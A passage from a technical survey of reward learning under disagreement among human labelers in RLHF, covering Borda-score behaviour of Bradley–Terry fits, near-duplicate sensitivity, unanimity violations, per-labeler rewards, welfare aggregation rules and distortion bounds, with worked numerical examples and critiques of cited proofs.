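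Under a single Bradley–Terry model, log odds add. The log odds of A over B are −0.05 and those of B over C are 1.00, so those of A over C should be 0.95, or a 72% preference for A. The actual preference is 64%, so no reward function reproduces all three preferences.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of Bradley–Terry labelers. Realizability can therefore fail even if the reward model can assign any score to any response. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that a Bradley–Terry reward exists exactly when the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of responses. The reward can still be wrong when this condition holds, because a consistent habit, such as favouring familiar formats, also satisfies it.

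Disagreement can produce a majority cycle. If three equal groups rank the responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then two-thirds of labelers prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same proportions as an example. The log odds around the cycle sum to 3 log 2, or 2.08, while the log odds implied by any reward function sum to 0. If all pairs are equally common, the MLE gives the three responses the same reward.

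### The estimate ranks responses by Borda score

The MLE still converges to something when no reward fits. To see what, take one prompt, unlimited data and a reward model with a separate score for each response. Both responses in a pair come independently from the same distribution D, and P(y, z) is the probability that a random labeler prefers y to z, with P(y, y) = 1/2. The MLE minimises

−E[P(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))],

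where the average is over y and z drawn from D. The derivative with respect to r(y) is the probability of drawing y times

E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))] − E_z[P(y, z)].

At the minimum this is zero for every response, so

E_z[P(y, z)] = E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))].

The left side is the Borda score of y, the probability that a random labeler prefers y to a randomly drawn alternative. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. One response therefore has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

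Halpern and colleagues trace the identity displayed above to work by Zermelo, who assumed the data followed a Bradley–Terry model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the ranking result to RLHF. Their version adds a small penalty on squared rewards, which guarantees a finite solution and leaves the order unchanged.

In the example above, with all pairs equally common, the average win rates against the other two responses are 56% for A, 62% for B and 32% for C. The fitted rewards are 0.69, 0.86 and 0. They predict each pairwise preference with an error of about 3 percentage points, but match every response's average win rate exactly.

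The policy that exactly solves the penalised objective multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that rises with its Borda score, and Shirali and colleagues show the same for DPO. The proof requires all responses to be compared with the same mix of opponents. If some responses are mostly compared with weak opponents, the MLE still matches each response's win rate, but the resulting order need not follow the Borda scores.

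### How the sampled responses decide the winner

Now suppose labelers make no random errors. Of these labelers, 60% rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Score against the other two | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | 0 |

B gets the highest reward, although A is the first choice of 60% of labelers and beats each of the others by a majority. If the developer removes C from the data, A wins 60 to 40, even though no labeler has changed their mind about A or B. C affects the result only because B beats it more often than A does.

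The outcome also depends on how often C appears. If A and B are equally common, B wins when C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses, and A wins when C makes up less. Neither more comparisons nor better coverage helps, since every pair is already in the data. In an example by Shirali and colleagues with Bradley–Terry labelers, raising one response's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

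### Near-duplicates

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so an answer's share of the data can reflect how the developer sampled responses. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) require that adding a near-duplicate response have little effect on the rewards. For any tolerance δ, there should be a distance such that adding a response within that distance of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than δ. The two similar responses should also receive rewards within δ of each other.

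They prove that the regularised MLE fails this test. In their counterexample, three groups of Bradley–Terry labelers disagree about responses a, b and c. Response a wins 53% of the time against a response drawn at random from the three, b wins 50% and c wins 47%. After the developer adds an exact copy of c, a wins 51% and b wins 53%, so b now has the highest reward. The copy helps b because b beats c 64% of the time, while a beats c only 45% of the time.

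One remedy is to weight each response by the share of the response space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. The loss for each pair is then multiplied by the weights of both responses. For example, suppose the space is a square and the data contain three of its corners, one of which has a weight of 0.375. Adding a response near that corner splits its weight between the two, which together have 0.42, and changes the other weights only slightly.

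The weighted MLE passes the test if each labeler's reward changes gradually across the space and the data contain enough comparisons of every pair. It still ranks responses by Borda score, but with opponents drawn according to the weights instead of their frequency in the data. The developer must therefore choose the space and how to measure distance in it, and reweighting doesn't determine which choices are right. In the 60–40 example, the winner would depend on how much of the space lies closest to C.

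Procaccia and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of Paris and act as labelers who valued food, art and romance differently. Under the standard method, adding near-duplicate descriptions changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. The weighted method's rewards stayed roughly the same. This test shows that the problem can occur with real text, but not how common it is.

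### Hidden context and the strength of preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement as one case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the labeler's identity and the instructions the labeler followed. In their model, a labeler's choice is certain once the hidden context is known.

Under this model, each labeler places a response at some percentile among the sampled responses, and the Borda score is the average of these percentiles. It therefore depends on how many alternatives each labeler ranks below the response, but not on how strongly the labeler prefers the response to them.

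Ranking responses by Borda score can lead to a different choice from ranking them by average reward. Suppose the 60% group in the last example gives A, B and C rewards of 10, 1 and 0, and the 40% group gives them 0, 2 and 1. The average rewards are 6, 1.4 and 0.4. In every pair, a majority prefers the response with the higher average, but B has the highest Borda score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist. They also show that the two orders agree if labelers' deviations from the average reward are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each, with mild limits on the shape of that distribution.

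Their main example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, but the information matters greatly to a minority. Suppose seeing it lowers the reward by 0.1 for 80% of users and raises it by 5 for the other 20%. Including it then raises the average reward by 0.92, but if labelers always choose the response they prefer, 80% of them will choose the one without it.

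With Bradley–Terry noise, the same information wins 58% of comparisons, because users who barely mind it choose almost at random, while those who need it almost always choose it. The noise therefore gives more weight to the minority's stronger preference, but the learner can still lose average welfare.

Giving labelers different instructions can have a similar effect. In HH-RLHF, some labelers chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels gave the harmful answer the higher score 52% of the time, and one trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time. A model trained on both did so 25% of the time.

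They then fitted a distribution of rewards to each response instead of a single number. Scoring responses by the bottom 1% of this distribution reduced how often the models scored harmful answers higher to 20% or 13%, depending on the type of distribution. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary combined model. The improvement came from the cautious scoring, since the same models scored harmful answers higher at least 30% of the time without it. A wide distribution doesn't show that labelers disagree, because random errors by a single labeler would widen it too.

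### When pooling finds the compromise

A well-known example of pooling gone wrong is less damaging than it appears. Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, consider two equal groups and three options:

| Option | Reward for group 1 | Reward for group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 − ε | 1 − ε | 1 − ε |

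The preprint argues that pooled comparisons cannot distinguish the options, so the learned policy chooses among them at random and earns less than 2/3 on average. Learning a separate reward for each group could instead lead to a policy that always recommends the compromise and earns 1 − ε. The preprint gives B as the compromise, but only C earns 1 − ε.

The options tie only if labelers choose without noise, but the paper later assumes noisy Bradley–Terry choices. With ε = 0.1, group 1 prefers C to A 47.5% of the time and group 2 prefers it 71% of the time. C therefore beats A in 59% of pooled comparisons, and by symmetry it beats B equally often. C's fitted reward is 0.38 higher than A's or B's, close to the true difference of 0.4 in average reward. If the reference policy outputs each option a third of the time, the exact solution at β = 0.1 outputs C 96% of the time.

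The result depends on the choice sharpness. At a sharpness of 5, C beats A 68% of the time, but at 50 it wins only 50.3% of the time, which is nearly a tie. Zhong and colleagues' point about pooling is thus correct for labelers who almost never choose against their preferences, but with noisier labelers, pooling works at its best in this example.

Pooling can also favour a compromise with a lower average reward. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, every labeler values medium summaries at 1. A third of labelers value long summaries at 4 and short ones at 0, another third value short ones at 4 and long ones at 0, and the rest value both at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, but medium summaries have the highest Borda score, though they win only 50.3% of comparisons. At β = 0.1, with a reference policy that gives each length the same probability, training raises the probability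 of medium summaries from 33% to 36%. Removing the KL penalty would raise it to 100%.

### For and against Borda

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over narrow but strong support. In the 60–40 example, B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40% of labelers. A developer who must give everyone the same chatbot could reasonably choose B. The usual criticism is that such a rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

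Another argument for percentiles is that they limit each labeler's influence. It is difficult to compare how strongly different people feel, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The drawback is that a minority with a great deal at stake, like the students who need the grant, gets no extra weight. This matters less when choices are noisy. The title of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, even calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", referring to its effect on average welfare.

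The dependence on the sampled responses is harder to defend. Voters in an election usually agree to choose between a given set of candidates, but in RLHF the candidates are whatever responses a language model happened to generate. A developer can argue that B is a better compromise than A, but not that the answer should change because C appeared in 15% of the data instead of 25%. Borda also gives labelers a reason to misreport their preferences, for example by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last.

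### How a unanimous preference can be reversed

If every labeler prefers y to z, a reward model with a separate score for each response will score y higher. This is because y does at least as well as z against every other response and better in their direct comparison, so it has a higher Borda score. The guarantee can fail when the scores share parameters.

For a linear reward with d features, the MLE no longer matches the win rate of every response. It has only d weights, so it can match only d averages:

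E[z · σ(θ · z)] = E[z · P(z)].

Here z is the feature difference of a pair and P(z) is the share of labelers who prefer its first response. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of averaging can give each labeler the same expected benefit as if one randomly chosen labeler made all the decisions. This holds when noise-free labelers with linear rewards are equally likely to label any pair, and the model then chooses between the responses in similar pairs with its fitted probabilities. But matching averages does not guarantee that the model orders the responses in any particular pair correctly.

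*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a learned reward model can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every labeler agrees which is better. The theorem covers the logistic loss and most other convex losses, so changing the link function does not solve the problem. It holds even if every labeler's ranking comes from a linear reward on the same features and the learner sees every ranking in full.

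A small example, similar to one in a proof in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026), shows how this happens. Two-thirds of labelers care only about detail, and the other third care only about brevity. They make no random errors, and all pairs are equally common.

| Response | Detail | Brevity | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | −9 | 0.88 |
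| b | 5 | −5 | 0.50 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Every labeler prefers c′ to c because c′ is slightly more detailed and slightly briefer. But the fitted weights are −0.01 for detail and −0.11 for brevity, so c′ scores below c, even though no labeler dislikes either quality.

The weights follow from the disputed pairs, in each of which two-thirds of labelers prefer the more detailed response, however large the difference in detail. Since c and c′ are almost identical, the data contain twice as many comparisons of b with one of them as of b with a. The fit therefore puts b 0.50 above c, but a only 0.38 above b. Moving from c to b adds 5 units of detail and gives up 5 of brevity, while moving from b to a adds the same detail but gives up only 4 of brevity. A linear model can fit the smaller increase in reward from b to a only by giving brevity a negative weight. The weight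 on detail must then be slightly negative to keep b 0.50 above c.

The direct comparison of c′ with c can't correct this, because the two responses are so similar that their rewards stay nearly equal under any moderate weights. Getting their order wrong therefore barely affects the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget for reward differences, which the fit uses on long or common comparisons. The limit comes from disagreement, since large weights would make the model confidently wrong about many labelers' choices.

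Ranking two nearly identical responses in the wrong order does little harm by itself, but the reward model also applies the wrong weights to responses outside the data. A response with 5 more units each of detail and brevity than c would be better for everyone, yet the reward model would score it about 0.6 lower than c.

### Richer rewards and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy show that making a reward model more flexible does not guarantee unanimity. Unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. Each such model fails on some dataset, but a larger model may handle that dataset correctly. For polynomials, their construction uses 4 responses for degree 1 and 112 for degree 10.

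More informative features cannot remove the disagreement either. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into a part from features that fail to distinguish responses and a part from preferences that no single reward can fit. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because they reveal preference cycles that coarser features hid. In their experiments, the total was often lowest for an intermediate number of features. This pattern cannot hold in general for ideal training with unlimited data, since an unrestricted scoring function could always ignore the extra features.

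Another option is to change how the learner combines the labels. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that fills a ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the responses that some linear reward can place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most other responses by majority vote. The resulting ranking respects unanimity, and it matches the majority's choice on every pair whenever a linear reward can. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) pursues the same two properties with a different method based on linear programming. Ge and colleagues' rule requires the majority's choice on every pair, but RLHF datasets compare only a few pairs. The rule also produces only a ranking, whereas training a policy with a KL penalty requires meaningful reward differences.

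Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data instead. They prove that, under further assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the feature differences all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. The guarantee extends to responses outside the data, but the reward can still contradict a consistent majority. Pairs sampled from a language model are unlikely to be this evenly spread, so a developer would have to select or reweight comparisons to come closer to the condition. Hollender and Kraiczy think the most natural use is training on a few written principles, treating each principle as a labeler, because a large group of people will rarely be unanimous.

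## Learning one reward per labeler and combining them

Fitting a single reward model resolves disagreements between labelers by Borda score, whether or not the developer would have chosen that rule. Developers can instead fit a separate reward for each labeler and choose explicitly how to combine them. Each reward is then harder to estimate, because each labeler supplies only part of the data. Combining the rewards also requires a value judgement about how one person's gain compares with another's loss.

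### Features that labelers share

Zhong and colleagues, who gave the three-option example of pooling gone wrong, assume that labeler m has a linear reward R_m with weights θ_m, and that the weights of all M labelers have a common structure:

θ_m = U · α_m.

All labelers share U, a matrix with d rows and r columns, and each labeler m has their own list of r weights, α_m. For example, if r = 3, labelers might differ only in how much they value detail, warmth and caution, each of which is some combination of the d features. The learner doesn't know these combinations in advance, so the MLE estimates U and all the α_m together.

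With n comparisons per labeler, Zhong and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every labeler's estimate satisfies

‖θ̂_m − θ_m‖_(Σ_m) ≤ C · √( r²/n + (d r² log d + r log(M/δ)) / (Mn) ).

Σ_m is the covariance of the feature differences in labeler m's pairs. The r²/n term does not shrink as more labelers join. Most of the other term comes from learning U, which all labelers share.

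With d = 100, r = 3, M = 1,000, n = 2,000 and δ = 5%, the two terms are 0.0045 and 0.0021, so the error is about 0.08 if C = 1. Learning from one labeler's data alone would give an error of √(d/n), or 0.22, and reaching 0.08 would take about 15,000 comparisons from that labeler. Pooling the data helps because the learner estimates 3,300 numbers, rather than 100,000, from the two million comparisons.

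Sharing starts to help only at about 46 labelers. With 10 labelers, the formula gives a bound of 0.46, which is worse than learning alone. The bound stays above 0.067 no matter how many labelers join.

The theorem also assumes that labelers' weights are spread fairly evenly over all r dimensions. The guarantee is weakest for values that few people hold. If only one labeler in a thousand cares about caution, for example, the data contain little information about that dimension and the constant C becomes large.

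### Why a few labels per person are not enough

The theorem requires n to be well above d + log(M/δ). The proof uses this to show that each labeler's own pairs cover every feature direction about as well as the full distribution does. Zhong and colleagues remark that on the order of r² comparisons can be enough to learn one person's reward. In the example r² is nine, but their theorem applies only if each labeler gives well over 100 comparisons.

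If 100,000 people each label five pairs, the developer has half a million comparisons, but the theorem guarantees nothing because each person labels too few. A small professional panel can have too few labelers. InstructGPT's 40 or so labelers supplied up to 30,000 pairs each, but with r = 3 and d = 4,096, the bound improves on learning each labeler's reward separately only when there are more than about 75 labelers.

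Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, allow the shared part to be a neural network instead of a matrix. For a matrix, their bound has the same order as Zhong and colleagues' bound, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method can guarantee a gap below a constant times the coverage coefficient times √(r/n) for each labeler. Other labelers' data can reveal the shared features, but not how much weight a particular labeler gives them.

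Park and colleagues also analyse a newcomer whose labels were not used to learn the shared features. The learner keeps those features fixed and fits only r weights, with an error of order √((r + log(1/δ))/n) plus whatever error remains in the features. Ignoring constants and the remaining error, a newcomer needs about 120 comparisons to reach the accuracy that would take 2,000 from their own labels alone. A developer could therefore collect many labels from each member of a large panel and far fewer from everyone else, provided the panel's values include those of the newcomers.

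Another way to use sparse data is to predict a labeler's reward from their known characteristics, so that data from one person helps estimate the rewards of similar people. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) combines this idea with a low-dimensional reward model.

If the goal is to represent a population rather than each of its members, it is best to spread the comparisons across as many people as possible. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proves an error bound that supports this. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comparison comes from a different person. With a fixed set of people, some error remains no matter how many comparisons each person makes.

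Suppose half of a population prefers A to B 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. A developer buys 1,000 labels to estimate the overall rate, which is 50%. The standard error is 1.6 percentage points if 1,000 people give one label each, but 6.5 points if 10 people give 100 labels each, mostly because the estimate then depends on which 10 people took part.

### Personal, clustered and pooled models

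A personal model has high variance because it uses little data, while a pooled model is biased for anyone who differs from the average. Suppose labelers' true reward differences for one pair average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The pooled estimate is then off by about 0.5 for a typical labeler, even with unlimited data. An estimate from one labeler's n comparisons of that pair is off by about 2/√n, so it becomes more accurate than the pooled estimate only after about 16 comparisons.

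Clustering is a compromise. Park and colleagues fit K rewards and assign each labeler to the one that best explains that labeler's choices. Leaving out the error in the shared features, they bound the average gap per labeler by a term of order

κ · ( rK log(n/r)/n + b² )^(1/4),

where κ is 1 over the smallest slope of the link and b measures how much labelers' choices differ from those of their cluster. More clusters raise the first term and lower b. Because of the fourth root, halving the statistical part of the bound takes about 16 times as many comparisons. The result also assumes that the data cover every policy, since a pessimistic version would need a confidence set for every possible assignment of labelers to clusters.

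The first term doesn't shrink as more labelers join, although pooling data within clusters should help. If every labeler belongs exactly to one of K types, counting the candidate rewards suggests a better rate. There are K^M ways to assign labelers to types and Kd weights to fit, so the average squared error in predicted choices should be of order (log K)/n + Kd/(Mn), up to logarithms. With K = 5, d = 100, M = 1,000 and n = 10, this is 0.21, compared with d/n = 10 when each labeler's reward is learned separately. Clustering can help even when each person labels fewer pairs than there are features, although ten labels may be too few to identify a particular person's type.

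### Choosing a welfare function

After learning a reward for each labeler, the developer must combine the rewards. Zhong and colleagues consider three rules: the average (utilitarian welfare), the product (Nash welfare) and the minimum, which depends only on the worst-off labeler's reward. In the example below, the best response is different under each rule.

| Response | Labeler 1 | Labeler 2 | Average | Product | Minimum |
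|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | **0.55** | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | **0.18** | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | **0.4** |

All three rules belong to a family of rules that satisfy six standard axioms, including that everyone counts equally and that moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes the outcome worse. Within this family, only the average gives the same choice when a constant is added to one labeler's reward, and only the product gives the same choice when one labeler's reward is multiplied by a positive number.

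Comparisons determine only reward differences, so the product and the minimum require a zero point for each labeler. Zhong and colleagues use the reward of the response that the labeler likes least. The result therefore depends on bad responses that no sensible policy would give. Suppose the worst available response gives both labelers 0, as the table implies. If we add a response that labeler 1 values at 0 and labeler 2 at −1, labeler 2's rewards for A, B and C, measured from the new zero point, become 1.1, 1.3 and 1.4. The products are then 1.1, 0.78 and 0.56, and the minimums are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. Both rules now pick A, although each labeler's reward differences among A, B and C are unchanged.

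Park and colleagues use a different family,

(1/a) · log( average over m of e^(a·R_m) ),

which approaches the average as a goes to 0 and the minimum as a goes to −∞. In the table's example it picks A at a = 0, B at a = −3 and C at a = −10. Adding the same constant to everyone's reward doesn't affect the choice, but adding a constant to one person's reward can, unless a is 0. They also propose asking labelers for a probability for each answer, with payments that discourage misreporting.

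This choice is necessary no matter how much data is available. Zhong and colleagues prove that when two labelers want opposite responses, any policy can leave one of them with a gap of at least half the largest possible reward.

### The guarantee for the combined policy

The policy guarantee of Zhong and colleagues applies pessimism to welfare, with the worst case taken over all M labelers' confidence sets. With Γ for the bound on the estimation error above, they prove for all three rules that

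gap ≤ C · M · Γ · Λ.

Λ is the largest coverage coefficient of any labeler. For the average, which appears in the theorem as a sum over labelers, Λ involves only the best policy. For the product and the minimum, it also involves the policies that give each labeler their least-liked response, because those responses set the zero points.

With the numbers above, M · Γ is about 80. When welfare is the sum over labelers, dividing by M gives a gap in average welfare of 0.08 · Λ, so the factor of M is harmless.

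It makes the bound useless for the product of a thousand people's rewards, though the theorem can be informative for a handful of stakeholders. If every labeler's reward is between 0 and 1 above the zero point, the product is at most 1, and if 1,000 labelers each get 0.9, it is about 10^−46. The appendix also shows that C includes a factor of (2LB)^(M−1), where L limits the length of the features and B limits the length of the weights. With 1,000 labelers and LB = 1, this factor is about 10^300.

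For the minimum, the factor M appears because the proof bounds the largest of M errors by their sum. A sharper argument would use only the largest error and remove the factor, but it would have to measure coverage prompt by prompt. The proof replaces the average size of the errors across prompts with the size of their average, which can be much smaller because errors on different prompts can cancel, but they need not cancel in a minimum across labelers.

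Zhong and colleagues also state a lower bound of order M · Λ · √(r/n), and conclude that serving several labelers takes more data than serving one. But their construction gives every labeler the same reward, so the factor M comes from raising one reward to the M-th power, not from disagreement among labelers. The proof also leaves out the fact that the M datasets together contain M times as much information about that reward as one dataset does. Correcting for this lowers the bound by a factor of √M.

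Coverage is a demanding condition here because it applies to each labeler's own data. Suppose 999 labelers have a coefficient of 1 and one has a coefficient of 10. The theorem then uses 10 for everyone. This is overly cautious for average welfare, since averaging the individual errors gives a factor of about 1.01. The larger coefficient can matter for minimum welfare, because the poorly covered labeler may be the worst off.

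Setting the zero points also requires each labeler to compare responses that show how bad the least-liked one is, and a well-trained reference policy rarely produces such responses. Zhong and colleagues mention using the reward of a reference policy as the zero point instead, which is easier to cover. With that zero point, a developer who uses the product must exclude policies that leave any labeler below zero, because two negative values multiply to a positive number.

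### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the minimum to groups of labelers. They first prove a lower bound on how badly a single reward fits a group. If the group supplies a share s of the data, the distance between the pooled weights and the group's own weights is at least

(1 − s) · t / (4L).

Here t measures how distinctive the group's choices are. With two groups, it is the difference between their choice probabilities. The bound assumes that a single reward reproduces the average preferences exactly, which is often impossible for a mixed population.

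Suppose 80% of labelers give A a reward 1 higher than B, and the other 20% give B a reward 1 higher than A. The pooled reward difference is 0.57 in favour of A, which is off by 1.57 for the minority and 0.43 for the majority. With features of 0.5 and −0.5, the lower bound for the minority is 0.18, which is correct but loose.

Chakraborty and colleagues then derive a lower bound on the group's penalised gap, which they present as an impossibility result. The printed bound is proportional to (1 − s) · t, but for small t it should be proportional to the square of that quantity, because under a KL penalty the gap grows only with the square of a small reward error. Their proof outline also squares the mismatch.

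"Impossibility" here means that the policy does worse for a group than a policy tailored to that group. This is true of any single policy when groups disagree, including the one that maximises the minimum. In the example, with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives A and B equally often, the penalised gaps are as follows.

| Policy | Minority's gap | Majority's gap | Average gap per labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
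| Trained on the pooled reward | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Maximises the minimum | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Maximising the minimum reward helps the minority but lowers the majority's reward and the average reward. Whether this is an improvement is a value judgement outside the theorem's scope.

When group membership is unknown, the method uses a form of expectation–maximisation:

1. Start with one reward model per group.
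2. Assign each labeler to the model that gives that labeler's choices the highest probability.
3. Refit each model to the labelers assigned to it, and repeat from step 2 until the assignments settle.
4. Train the policy, at each update using the reward of the group that currently has the lowest value.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4 to simulate 60 labelers from two groups with different preferences. After four rounds, the procedure had assigned every labeler to the correct group. A single reward model predicted 70% of the second group's choices when the groups were equally large, but only 42% when that group was outnumbered ten to one. Judged by the second group's preferences, policies trained on such skewed data beat the original model in about 45% of comparisons, while the max–min policies won 56% to 60%.

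However, the max–min reward models appear to have been trained on an even mix of labelers. Compared with a single reward trained on an even mix, max–min's advantage for the second group was 8 percentage points on one dataset and 2 to 3 on the other two. Each test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

### When the worst-off group is also small

The max–min objective depends heavily on the reward model of the worst-off group, which is the least accurate if that group supplied little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that the max–min method served a minority poorly when that minority supplied less than about 20% of the data. Assuming that group membership is known, they instead learn shared features from everyone's data and fit only a few weights per group, much as Zhong and colleagues do for individuals.

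The experiments used film reviews, where the minority mostly wanted a positive tone, and maths problems, where it mostly wanted guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths.

| Minority share | Reviews: separate models | Reviews: shared features | Maths: separate models | Maths: shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
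| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Shared features helped most when the minority was small. On maths, they did worse when the minority share was 15% or 20%. This fits the bias-variance trade-off, because a restricted model can hurt a group that has enough data of its own.

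The accompanying theory is less convincing than the experiments. Mukherjee and colleagues state that every group's error shrinks with the size of the whole dataset, whatever the size of the group, which cannot be true in general. If there are two shared traits and the minority has labeled one pair, no amount of majority data can show which trait the minority values. The bounds for individual labelers don't have this problem because they include a term that depends on each person's own n.

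Their sample-complexity theorem also relies on a claim that the worst-off group is the one whose own best penalised policy is the most random. This claim is false, because subtracting a constant from a group's rewards makes the group worse off without changing its best policy. For example, suppose there are two responses and the reference policy gives them equally often. If one group values both responses at 0 and the other values them at −10 and −11, the second group is worse off under every policy, but the first group's best policy is more random.

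Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the linear form makes rewards comparable across groups. It does so only because it gives a reward of 0 to any response whose features are all 0. Adding the same vector to every response's features would leave all predicted choices unchanged but could change which group counts as worst off.

### A minimum for one group

A developer can also maximise one group's reward while guaranteeing another group a minimum. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* analyses this problem with a KL penalty. For target reward R₁ and protected reward R₂, the best policy is proportional to

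π_ref · exp((R₁ + λR₂)/β),

where λ is 0 if the policy meets the minimum anyway, and otherwise just large enough to meet it. The minimum therefore acts like a weight on the protected group that the algorithm sets automatically.

Suppose the target group values A at 1 and B at 0, the protected group values A at 0 and B at 1, and the reference policy produces both equally often. At β = 1 and λ = 0, the policy produces B 27% of the time, so the protected group's expected reward is 0.27. Raising that to 0.4 requires λ = 0.59, and raising it to 0.5 requires λ = 1.

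If the error in R₁ is at most ε₁ on every response, it lowers the objective by at most ε₁²/(2β), as with the fast rates for a single reward. An error of ε₂ in R₂ can make the policy miss the minimum by ε₂. A cautious version of the algorithm raises the minimum by ε₂ and then, with probability at least 1 − δ, either meets the original minimum or reports that it cannot certify a policy. This version can lose up to about 2λε₂ in the objective, and that loss shrinks only like 1/√n.

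A minimum reward for the protected group also needs a fixed zero point for the reward. This isn't necessary if the constraint instead requires the group's reward to exceed its value under the reference policy by a fixed amount, because the reward's additive constant cancels. However, that constraint guarantees an improvement over the reference policy rather than an absolute level of reward.

In an experiment with about 74,000 comparisons labeled for both safety and helpfulness, the algorithm maximized safety subject to a minimum for helpfulness. The policy chose between two recorded responses per prompt and met the minimum almost exactly on the training prompts. Both scores came from the fitted reward models, so the result shows that the optimization worked but not whether people would be satisfied. The theorem gives no useful guarantee here because the fitted weights have a length of about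 116, and using that as the limit B makes 1/γ, which multiplies the error bound, about 10^101.

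## What comparisons cannot reveal about average welfare

Learning a separate reward for each labeler takes many labels per person. If each person gives only one label, the developer learns how often one response beats another across the population, but almost nothing about individuals. Even with unlimited data, these pooled win rates do not show which response has the higher average reward.

### Equal win rates, unequal rewards

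Suppose labelers compare two responses, y and a rival, with a choice sharpness of η = 10. 43.2% of labelers value y at 1 and the rival at 0, while the other 56.8% value the rival at 0.2 and y at 0. Labelers who favour y almost always choose it, but those who favour the rival still choose y 12% of the time. As a result, y wins 50% of comparisons, just as it would if everyone were indifferent, even though its average reward is 0.43 and the rival's is only 0.11, a difference of 0.32.

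This happens because the logistic curve flattens. A labeler who prefers y by 1 picks it 50 percentage points more often than an indifferent labeler would, and one who prefers the alternative by 0.2 picks y 38 points less often. A preference that is five times as strong therefore shifts the win rate only 1.3 times as much. Halpern and colleagues explain that every nonlinear link function creates the same ambiguity. With a linear link, the amount by which a win rate exceeds 50% would be proportional to the average reward difference.

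The response with the higher average reward can also have the lower win rate. If only 40% of labelers favour y, it loses 53% of comparisons, although its average reward is still 0.28 higher.

In both examples, a minority has strong preferences and the majority has weak opposing ones. If labelers' reward differences were spread symmetrically around their average, the response with the higher average reward would always win more than half of its comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relies on symmetry assumptions to recover average reward, but we cannot tell from a pair's pooled win rate whether its reward differences are symmetric.

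### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss by a method's distortion, which is the largest ratio, over all populations, of the best achievable average reward to the average reward of the policy the method learns. The best possible distortion is 1. They assume that every labeler has rewards between 0 and 1 and follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same η. In the example where 40% favour y, always giving the rival gives an average reward of 0.12 instead of 0.40, a ratio of 3.3.

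Some distortion is unavoidable. For a single prompt and unlimited labelers who each give one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(η) = (η/2) · (e^η + 1) / (e^η − 1),

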